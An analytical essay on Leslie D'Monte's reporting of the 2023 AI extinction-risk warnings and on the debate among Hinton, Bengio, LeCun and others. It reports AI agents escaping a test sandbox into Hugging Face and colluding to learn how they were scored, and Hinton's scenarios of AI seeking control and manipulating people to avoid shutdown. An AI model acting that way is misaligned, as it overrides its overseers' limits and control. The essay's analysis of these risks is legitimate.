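# Leslie D'Monte on AI existential risk and the 2023 debate

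## Leslie D'Monte and the AI warnings of 2023

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and science for Mint, a business newspaper. In 2023 his beat came to include a dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day destroy humanity. Philosophers and some computer scientists had worried for years about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but now more prominent people were voicing the worry publicly. Between late March and the end of May, some of the best-known scientists in the field signed public warnings, and by the end of that period heads of companies building the most advanced systems had signed too. Reporters like D'Monte had to explain this to readers who mostly knew AI as a business story.

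D'Monte came to the subject as a technology generalist. According to the author's note for D'Monte and Kolla's *AI Rising* (2023), he had worked in journalism for almost three decades as a reporter and editor, and his interests include blockchain, quantum computing, genetics and electric vehicles. He was a Knight Science Journalism Fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010–11. At Mint he has been a senior associate editor and one of three hosts of Techcetra, the paper's weekly technology podcast. In a short profile of himself, D'Monte also mentions the Mint newsletter, a TEDx talk and his work curating technology events.

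*AI Rising: India's Artificial Intelligence Growth Story* came out on 20 June 2023, in the middle of the dispute. D'Monte wrote the 272-page book with Jayanth N. Kolla, the founder of the research and consulting firm Convergence Catalyst, who advises multinationals and startups on their products. The publisher pitched it to students, entrepreneurs, policymakers, executives and investors who wanted enough background to form their own opinion of AI. In the pitch, the publisher also raised the questions of whether AI would take their jobs or become self-aware, and mentioned OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had gained more than 100 million users within two months of its launch.

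### The pause letter

The first of the year's two big warnings came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but reached the newspapers a week later. The institute called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time. Training means building a model by running enormous amounts of data through it, so the labs could have kept selling and studying their existing models. The institute wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

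The institute argued for stopping on the grounds that AI systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, and that nobody, including their makers, could fully understand, predict or reliably control them. Yet the labs, it said, were in an "out-of-control race" to build stronger ones. It warned that this could lead to floods of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, even the fulfilling ones, and machines that might outnumber and replace human beings. It held that unelected technology executives should not decide such matters for everyone else. It said the builders should go ahead only when they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that the greater the potential effects, the stronger that reason should be.

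OpenAI had written that it might at some point become important to get independent review before training and to limit the growth of computing power. The institute agreed and said that the time had come.

Some of the worries in this argument concern existential risk, and others concern present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or can do now, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. A person could sign with either kind of worry in mind. The institute's first footnote also covers both. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book about machines far cleverer than people, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models.

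The letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The rules were to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also called on governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. It gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed measuring the total computation that goes into a training run, with a pause above some threshold.

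In the same follow-up, the institute answered the objection that rivals would catch up by arguing that six months was too short for other countries to do so. It also conceded that the regulatory work would take longer than six months. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the pause look like a way to start negotiations rather than a safety measure in its own right. The institute defended it in roughly those terms. It believed that the labs would themselves like to slow down but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had already halted some of their own experiments agreed on rules for resuming the work. The parallel is loose, since the AI labs were companies with products to sell.

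Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and others. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the American politician Andrew Yang. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the chief executive of one AI developer, Stability AI, and three research scientists from Google's DeepMind lab, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

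Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. By 5 May the institute's own count was 27,565, the most exact number available. Some early names were false because someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters or people with worse motives added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top.

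A day after the news broke, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, and much criticism from others. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. Six months later, the companies had still not paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

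Tegmark added that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Musk had made a similar admission in June, which Mollman covered in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023). Such statements are convenient after a request has failed, but other signatories whose reputations depended less on the outcome had the same attitude.

Thirty-seven of the experts who signed the letter explained their reasons in interviews and questionnaires. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many did not have existential risk as their main concern. All of them thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI at an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous speed. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others had regulators in mind, or a public that seemed to them to swing between seeing AI as a miracle and as doom. Their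 concerns included convincing falsehoods, people growing attached to chatbots, the misuse of open-source models, the speed of job losses and the power of a few large companies. They had no clear common programme. None would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they differed widely on how much regulation was wise.

Thirty-seven people are too few to represent the tens of thousands who signed the letter, and experts may have signed for different reasons from everyone else. But they are enough to show that not every signatory was endorsing the view that AI may wipe us out.

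### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter. He is a pioneer of neural networks, the brain-inspired systems that learn from examples and underlie today's AI, and journalists often call him the field's godfather. On 1 May 2023, he announced that he had left Google, where he had been a vice president and engineering fellow.

Some coverage suggested that Hinton had resigned in protest, and he objected. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had behaved very responsibly. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, thanked him and restated the company's commitment to a responsible approach. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm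 on AI* that Hinton, who was 75, also cited his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had come to think that machines might overtake people much sooner than he used to believe.

It was easy to confuse Hinton with the pause letter's signatories. He shared the general alarm but had not endorsed the six-month halt. DW attributes to Hinton a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase that matches the letter's first sentence word for word and may well have come from it.

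Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that Hinton did sign. The full text, given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed both this statement and the year's earlier text, which Hinton had not signed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, made up of executives, researchers and engineers.

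The center kept the text short on purpose. In a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes was more than twice as long as the statement, it explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion. The pause letter had called on specific companies to stop a specific activity by a specified means. The statement has no deadline, threshold or policy, and requires no immediate action from laboratories, so an executive could sign it and still approve a training run the same day. The signatures need not be insincere, since someone may honestly think the risk enormous and also think that one company stopping alone would achieve nothing. But signing the statement committed an executive to less than signing the letter would have.

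The sentence is also more modest than some of the publicity around it. Its claim is that reducing this risk deserves the kind of attention the world gives to pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might come. The center's own headline went further and described the risk itself as comparable in scale to nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, anticipated the complaint that attention to extinction meant neglect of present harms. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* quotes him as saying that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and malicious use are urgent dangers and that societies can manage several risks at once. He said it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. The Future of Life Institute had given much the same answer in March. Neither answer settles how to divide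 limited money and political attention among these risks.

### How D'Monte reported the warnings

Two signed Mint articles from these weeks show how D'Monte covered the subject. The earlier one, from 20 May, falls between Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. It is an interview with Rigvinath Chevala, the global chief technology officer of the analytics firm Evalueserve. Most of its announced topics are commercial: how companies can use generative AI (tools that produce text, images and the like) safely and productively, and how it will affect startups and employment. But in *'Generative AI can be seen; it's more cool than traditional AI'*, D'Monte (2023) also asks Chevala directly about the fear of catastrophe. He says that people are overawed by these tools but also scared, and that they imagine them becoming sentient and taking over the human race. He then asks for Chevala's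 position.

Chevala agreed that this was happening, then changed the subject. He said machine learning is already behind many of the applications people use every day, but it doesn't impress them because they can't see or touch it. This partly answers public nervousness, since familiarity does calm people, but it has little bearing on whether a far more capable system could escape human control. D'Monte's question had also skewed the discussion a little. He fairly described a popular fear of sentient machines, but the pause letter's argument assumes only that machines are powerful and hard to control, and a system might be both without being sentient.

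The second article, D'Monte's *Be afraid?* (2023), is about the warnings themselves. Mint published it on 2 June, three days after the extinction statement, as a primer of simple questions with brief answers. The first question is who is worried about AI. D'Monte starts with Harari, whom he describes as a consistent critic of AI and who was unsure whether humans could survive it. He then lists Harari among the thousands who had called for the six-month moratorium, along with Musk, Bengio, Marcus and Yang, and quotes from the extinction statement before turning to what these experts fear.

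This is an efficient introduction for a reader new to the subject. In a few lines it covers both texts, the length of the proposed pause, the GPT-4 threshold and several of the main names, and the word "thousands" avoids confusion over signature counts. Opening with Harari, a historian, rather than with one of the scientists who built the technology, such as Bengio, is more debatable. Harari was famous and his doubt was easy to grasp, but Bengio's worry was harder to dismiss as unfamiliarity with how the systems work.

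D'Monte's summary is inaccurate where it describes a large number of technology experts as having "reiterated" their view about extinction on 30 May. That is close to right for Bengio but not for Hinton, who had not signed the earlier letter. The letter also referred to losing control of civilisation without using the word "extinction". The introduction above the article, which may be an editor's work, describes the experts as "led by" Altman and insisting on heavy control of the technology. Altman was the signatory Mint's readers were most likely to know, but the Center for AI Safety had organised the effort, and the statement's one sentence does not specify what kind of control, if any, the signatories wanted.

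In his one aside, D'Monte finds it ironic that some of these experts had been praising generative AI until a couple of months before. The remark applies to Altman, whose company made ChatGPT, but not to Harari. Even Altman's position is less ironic than it looks, since a person can expect great benefits from a technology and still fear it. The Future of Life Institute had expressed both views in its letter, looking forward to a long and prosperous "AI summer" if the labs slowed down.

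## The arguments of Hinton and Bengio, and their critics' replies

Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds about the technology they had spent decades building, and now warned of its dangers. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023, thought the idea of an AI catastrophe was absurd. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he nevertheless had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people. He disagreed with Hinton and Bengio about whether people would stay in control of those machines.

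### From clever machines to dangerous ones

For most of his career Hinton assumed that computer models were weaker than the human brain. In 2023 he decided that they had an advantage no animal has. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and engineers can copy these exactly. Many copies can then learn different things and share the results at once. In Taylor (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them has just learned. In a talk that Brown covered, he said that teaching another person quantum mechanics is long and painful by comparison. He still thought GPT-4 was worse than a person at reasoning but had far more knowledge, and he expected its reasoning to improve fast. In a later interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he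 again said that this comparison between models and people was what had made him nervous at the start of 2023.

A machine could know a great deal and still be harmless, and Hinton accepted that computers have no built-in drive to eat or stay alive. But he worried that people would let them set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a goal, because this would make them more useful. According to Brown, Hinton then argued that such a system would soon find that gaining more control is a good subgoal. Control helps with almost anything else, so the system would not need malice or ambition to seek it.

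Hinton also argued that an AI system would not need a body, because one trained on every novel and all of Machiavelli would have learned how to manipulate people and could get them to act on its behalf. In *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, Hogg (2023) reports that by October Hinton was predicting that rogue systems would use this skill to avoid being switched off. Hinton had no solution. He thought stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. His one hope was that rivals might cooperate because a takeover would be bad for all of them.

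Hinton put this forward in talks and interviews, more as a worry than a worked-out argument. Bengio tried to write the argument down in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a May 2023 essay that starts from two hypotheses. One is that brains are biological machines, so engineers could in principle build human-level intelligence. The other is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Bengio concludes that once scientists understand the principles of intelligence, somebody could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own goals. He calls such a system "potentially rogue" if those goals do not strictly include human well-being.

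Bengio claims only that such a system could exist and might do catastrophic harm. He grants that a sceptic can accept this and still think that outcome unlikely. He replies that nobody yet knows how to reliably align a powerful system, or make it pursue what people actually want, and that small mismatches get worse as the system gets stronger. He compares the problem to that of corporations. Society wants useful goods from them but instructs them to maximise profit within the law, and the more powerful a corporation is, the better it gets at finding loopholes or lobbying to change the law.

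Bengio describes several ways an AI system could cause harm. In the simplest, someone who wants to kill many people tells the system to do it, which takes no programming skill if the system understands ordinary language. A system could also cause harm by accident. If asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus to kill people because humans are the main obstacle. Competition between companies or armies would also favour systems that act more independently, because they would tend to perform better.

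The virus example is the least convincing, because a system clever enough to design the virus would surely know that its owners did not want one. Bengio replies in the essay's sequel, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that understanding what people want is different from doing it. That is right, but the danger then depends on how well training works, which has to be tested by experiment. The evidence he had in 2023 was modest. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse racist and violent requests, and within months users had found ways around the restrictions.

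The safest AI Bengio could imagine would have no goals. It would try to understand the world and answer questions, as a scientist might, without acting on the answers. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop AI of this kind. He had already identified the main difficulty, which was that someone could write a program that asks the harmless system what to do next and then does it. Hobbyists had done roughly this with ChatGPT in a project called Auto-GPT. So he also wanted national laws and international treaties, beginning with a ban on giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4.

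In the FAQ, Bengio offers readers a way to put numbers on their own opinion. They estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society makes no major changes in regulation:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately order such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
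- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. As an illustration, if a reader puts A, B and C at 50 per cent each and D at 80 per cent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 per cent. If the reader's confidence in the defences (D) is instead 99 per cent, the risk falls to under 0.4 per cent. The output is a guess because the inputs are guesses, but the calculation helps show where people disagree. LeCun, for example, expected superhuman AI eventually but thought C unlikely and had great confidence in D.

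### Turbojets and the Munk Debate

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because the turbojet had not been invented yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expected the same to happen with AI.

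That same month, LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that superhuman intelligence would not appear overnight. Engineers would build weaker systems first, study them in a sealed-off computing environment, and turn them off if necessary. They would not give the machines a wish to dominate, which he said humans have because they evolved as social animals. Orangutans, he noted, are intelligent but don't have it. Bad actors, he argued, would face opponents who were more numerous, better funded and equipped with stronger AI. If nobody could make the technology safe, he said, nobody would build it, just as people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s but later dropped them as too dangerous.

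Bengio answers an almost identical objection in his FAQ, that regulating AI now is like writing airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. He admits that he used to think this way, but he argues that ChatGPT's popularity put the world well past the Wright brothers' stage, and he had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He concedes that it is hard to regulate something that does not exist yet, but says governments can license developers, audit them and require reports without knowing the final design, much as the rules on biological agents do not depend on the exact pathogen. He adds that governments should start early because they are slow.

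He is less patient with the argument that "you just don't build it". He replies that people can be greedy or mistaken, and that they sometimes knowingly take appalling risks, as with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty over whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He adds that an off switch may fail because software is easy to copy and people who depend on a system may resist unplugging it.

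The turbojet comparison has another weakness. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by learning from failures, which they could do because each failure left the rest of the world intact. The catastrophe Hinton and Bengio have in mind would leave no chance to learn from it. To defend the comparison, LeCun has to argue that small failures will come first and that people will heed them. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how companies behave, and the history of jet engines gives it limited support.

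LeCun and Bengio debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

Tegmark told The Hub that companies that kept human workers and managers would lose out to those that replaced them with AI. Armies and governments would face the same pressure, and people would end up neither needed nor in control. He called this the most obvious danger and the least discussed. Melanie Mitchell thought AI was nowhere near capable enough for that. She said the systems of 2023 were tools without desires. Their misuse worried her more, but she thought modern society's many layers made it resilient to shocks. She also distrusted the press coverage. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired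 a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had steered the model with prompts and done all the typing.

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives LeCun and Mitchell a narrow win because audience support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, notes that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email and did not say how many people replied. Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but that does not affect the point about the voting. Nor does the three-point drop support the claim, in a notice from Munk Debates (2023), that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, since people may have switched in both directions. Nearly two-thirds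 of those who cast a final vote still saw an existential threat after hearing two capable sceptics.

There is now much more to test than there was in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled in a year. By November 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

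METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a model still fails half of those at its time horizon. METR also measured ability, which does not tell us whether a system will act against its owners. But LeCun said in 2023 that it was hard enough to keep the best systems running for an hour without a crash. Although this is a different measure from METR's, it gives an idea of how far off he thought the problem was.

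An incident in July 2026 bears more directly on behaviour. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, the agents coordinated for days on an unauthorised message board. The Decoder reported the first explanation, that they were stealing solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it.

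This is close to what Hinton and Bengio had described. People gave a system an ordinary goal, and it took a harmful intermediate step they had not intended. The sandbox that LeCun relied on did not contain it. Melanie Mitchell's objection to the CAPTCHA story would be hard to repeat here, since OpenAI itself said the agents had acted on their own. LeCun could fairly answer that this motive does not resemble a wish to dominate, and that a break-in at one company is far from human extinction. The break-in is also the kind of small, early failure he expected engineers to learn from.

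In The Hub's interview, LeCun called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that within five years, by mid-2028, they would disappear and be replaced by more controllable systems that can reason and plan. So far companies have kept language models and made them better at reasoning and planning. This matters because his reassurance was conditional. He did not believe that scaling up those models would produce human-level intelligence, but he said that if it did, the result would be unsafe.

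### Who gains from the fear

By the autumn of 2023 the debate had turned to motives. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told The Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, models that anyone can download and adapt. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon to get damaging laws passed. He was describing regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage.

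Ng had been milder in June. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers (Ng, 2023), he said he could not see how AI would cause extinction and promised to talk to people who thought it might. But he already suspected that the issue was a convenient distraction for technology companies, because regulators working to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, would have less time for privacy or antitrust rules that would cost those companies money.

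Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. This is a convincing defence of Hinton himself. His investments gave him no obvious reason to raise the alarm either. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) mentions that he had put money into the AI company Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed talk of extinction as detached from reality. Bengio had never taken a job with a technology giant. But Ng's charge was against companies, and one scientist leaving one of them does not answer it. Executives with products to sell had also signed the extinction statement, and Melanie Mitchell told The Hub that it is great marketing to say your system is powerful enough to destroy humanity.

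LeCun made the charge more carefully, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping those who wanted to ban open research and protect their business. VentureBeat also quotes him declining to call the technology leaders liars. He thought some were sincerely worried but wrong, and too ready to believe that they could be trusted with AI when the public could not. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, since it was releasing its models openly and stricter rules might have stopped it from doing so.

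Some people outside the AI industry also worried about extinction. At a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives, from industries that included retail, soft drinks and manufacturing, said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. They had no special knowledge of the subject and may have been influenced by headlines, but most had no AI model to protect from competitors.

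Ng's argument about the effect on open source was stronger, because Bengio does propose withholding the code and weights of the most capable general systems, ideally by leaving them with neutral international organisations. Bengio would restrict access only to protect against systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and he wants to share the profits and prevent a few companies from concentrating power. But a large company could easily lobby for the restriction without supporting the sharing.

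By 2026, some evidence of the danger came from disclosures that embarrassed AI companies. OpenAI had to admit that its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic reported similar escapes from test environments. If the danger were only a sales pitch, the evidence should come mainly from the companies' publicity. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Those duties would fall on the companies running the most advanced agents, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to protect them. However, METR depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact parts of METR's report. Even if the danger is real, an established company can still use it to keep smaller ones out.

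### Present harms

Margaret Mitchell, a different researcher from LeCun's debating partner, had helped lead Google's AI ethics team. She told O'Brien that Hinton had spent a decade in a position of influence at Google and had not spoken up, even after the company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before companies turned them into products. Google later forced out Mitchell as well. Mitchell called it a privilege that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent to "worry about something farther off".

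Hinton's freedom to speak after May 2023 does not explain his silence before it. Her separate complaint about priorities does not depend on what he did at Google. If attention is limited, a speculative danger may draw it away from a certain one, especially when the people harmed by the certain one have less influence.

This is harder to say of Bengio, who had warned for years about biased data, job losses and automated weapons. In the same week as Mitchell's remarks, he told O'Brien that both short-term and long-term dangers were very serious. His main concern then was people using chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks and destabilise democracies. In his FAQ, he asks whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He adds that the publicity about extinction had sped up political discussion of AI regulation more than earlier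 efforts, and that audits, testing and oversight would help with both kinds of harm.

The climate comparison holds only in part. Droughts and rising seas share a cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Some AI harms also share a remedy. For example, an auditor who can inspect a model for bias may also be able to inspect it for dangerous abilities. Other harms need separate remedies, because a law against sexual images made without consent would not restrain a rogue system, and limiting autonomous agents would not help the women in those images.

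Funding raises the same problem. In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. The money would come from the development of more powerful systems and would not have to come from work on discrimination. But the proposal leaves open how much of the safety budget should go to each kind of harm.

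The Hugging Face break-in supports Bengio's view that the two kinds of risk overlap. It harmed a company in 2026, and it happened because people lost control of their own agents, which most people in 2023 would have considered a distant risk. Someone who cared only about present harms would now have reason to want the logs and outside investigations that METR has asked for. But most of the harms Margaret Mitchell listed are unrelated to agents escaping a test, and those investigations would not help the people she was speaking for.

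## Where D'Monte stands between alarm and dismissal

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun stated their views on AI and extinction publicly, but D'Monte's own opinion is much harder to find. Mint's *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI* (17 October 2023) has a headline that suggests a middle position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. D'Monte may have written the article, but he is one of several Mint journalists who cover AI. Because it has no byline on Magzter, the digital newsstand that carries Mint, it can be used as evidence of the argument in Mint but not of his opinion.

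### What D'Monte signed

D'Monte revealed little of his own view in the two 2023 articles that carry his name, the May interview with Chevala and the June primer on the extinction statement. He clearly thought the fear of AI deserved a business reader's attention, since he raised it in an interview that was mostly about commercial uses and then gave it a whole article. He did not say whether he shared the fear, predict when AGI would arrive, or ask any government, including India's, for particular rules. He came closest to a judgement when he remarked on the irony of experts fearing what they had just been praising, but he could have said that whether he believed the warning or thought it nonsense.

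His questions are slightly better evidence of his view. He mostly asked Chevala about using generative AI safely and about its effect on startups and jobs, so he gave more space to present harms than to extinction. That may only mean he knew what Mint's readers wanted. He has written far more than these two articles, and a single signed column on AGI could establish where he stands.

D'Monte wrote *AI Rising* with Kolla, so it is hard to know which of its opinions are D'Monte's. A blogger who reviewed a free copy wrote that they weigh the pros and cons of AI and consider how it might surpass human abilities, a prospect that left the blogger uneasy. The review also mentions jobs, security and personal information, and uses of AI in farming, healthcare and crowd management. This account is second-hand, and the blogger admits to knowing little about AI. Expecting machines to surpass people also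 doesn't imply expecting them to kill people, since LeCun expected machines to surpass people but ridiculed the idea that they would kill us.

The timing also limits what we can learn from the book. It came out three weeks after the extinction statement, so D'Monte and Kolla had almost certainly finished writing it by then. The publisher's description is optimistic and opens with "the long, harsh winter is over", a reference to the years when AI research lost funding and interest.

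### Mint's case for not waiting

The unnamed writer of Mint's October article starts with Musk, Hinton, Bengio and Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, who all believe that machines will soon think and act like humans. They also worry, the writer adds, that researchers cannot fully understand how the new models work. The writer then lists dangers that are all present harms: plagiarism, bias, the loss of thousands of routine jobs, and threats to security and privacy.

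Son is an odd member of this group because he did not sound worried. In the speech D'Monte quotes, covered in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023), Son predicted AGI within a decade and compared people who resist the technology to goldfish. D'Monte also goes too far in claiming that neural networks learn with no human programming or oversight. Engineers choose the data and set the training goal, and companies then use people's ratings of the answers to adjust the model.

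D'Monte is more convincing about what researchers can't explain. Researchers know the mathematics of each artificial neuron, but they struggle to connect it to the behaviour of the whole network. This makes it hard to diagnose a failure, fix it or certify that a model is safe. These problems exist whether or not AGI is close. LeCun thought the talk of extinction was ridiculous, but he still called the language models of 2023 intrinsically unsafe. So the two camps agreed that nobody could vouch for products already on sale, and a government could use that point.

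There was still no agreement on AGI itself in 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) covers two announcements made after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who wanted to deny or declare AGI could cite whichever score suited them.

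The word has also become looser since the time when it was confined to technical papers, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* warns policymakers that the term is contested and tells them to be especially suspicious when industry champions a policy centred on AGI. That is good advice for anyone drafting a law, because a law that took effect only when AGI arrived would have no clear starting date, and the companies it was supposed to restrain would be among those arguing most loudly about whether AGI had arrived.

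In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal also offer a more urgent argument for acting early. They point out that the leading developers are openly trying to build AGI and expect to succeed in two to five years. If the public waits to see whether they are right, it may lose its chance to influence what they build. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but governments would still have to decide what to do.

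### Which rules can come first

A little arithmetic helps here. Let c be the cost of a rule and h the value of the present harm it prevents. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the rule, r the share of that chance that the rule removes, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The rule is worth having when

h + (p × r × L) > c.

If h is greater than c, the rule is worth adopting even if p is zero. Hinton and LeCun could then both support it while still disagreeing about p, as long as the rule doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

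Liability for harm comes close to this. An article in The India Forum's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence-III* proposes that the companies that create, train and host a chatbot, and not just the user who typed the prompt, should bear a good part of the liability for its harmful output. A court can order compensation without knowing why a neural network did what it did, so the ignorance D'Monte describes is less of an obstacle. Liability also gives the company a reason to be careful, whatever it believes about AGI. It works less well for the most extreme harms, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets and no one would survive an extinction to claim them.

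Audits are useful under either view too, but the ignorance matters more for them. An auditor who has checked a model for both bias and dangerous abilities still cannot promise that it will behave well in untested situations. Researchers' difficulty in certifying safety is a reason both to inspect these systems and to distrust the certificates. If a government treated a passed audit as proof of safety, it could encourage companies to release models they would otherwise have held back.

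A halt to training is different, because h is small. Under the pause letter's proposal, companies could have kept selling their existing models, with whatever bias and misinformation came with them, so nearly all the benefit is in the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt causes a loss of 100 units, prevents 5 units of present harm and might help avert a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100,000. If the halt removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile once p is above about 1 per cent, but if it removes only a hundredth, p has to be nearly 10 per cent.

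So a small chance of extinction can justify an expensive rule, but only if the rule works. People who argue about a halt tend to focus on p, though r is at least as uncertain. If a halt let less careful developers catch up, r would be negative, and the people who fear AI most would have the most reason to oppose it.

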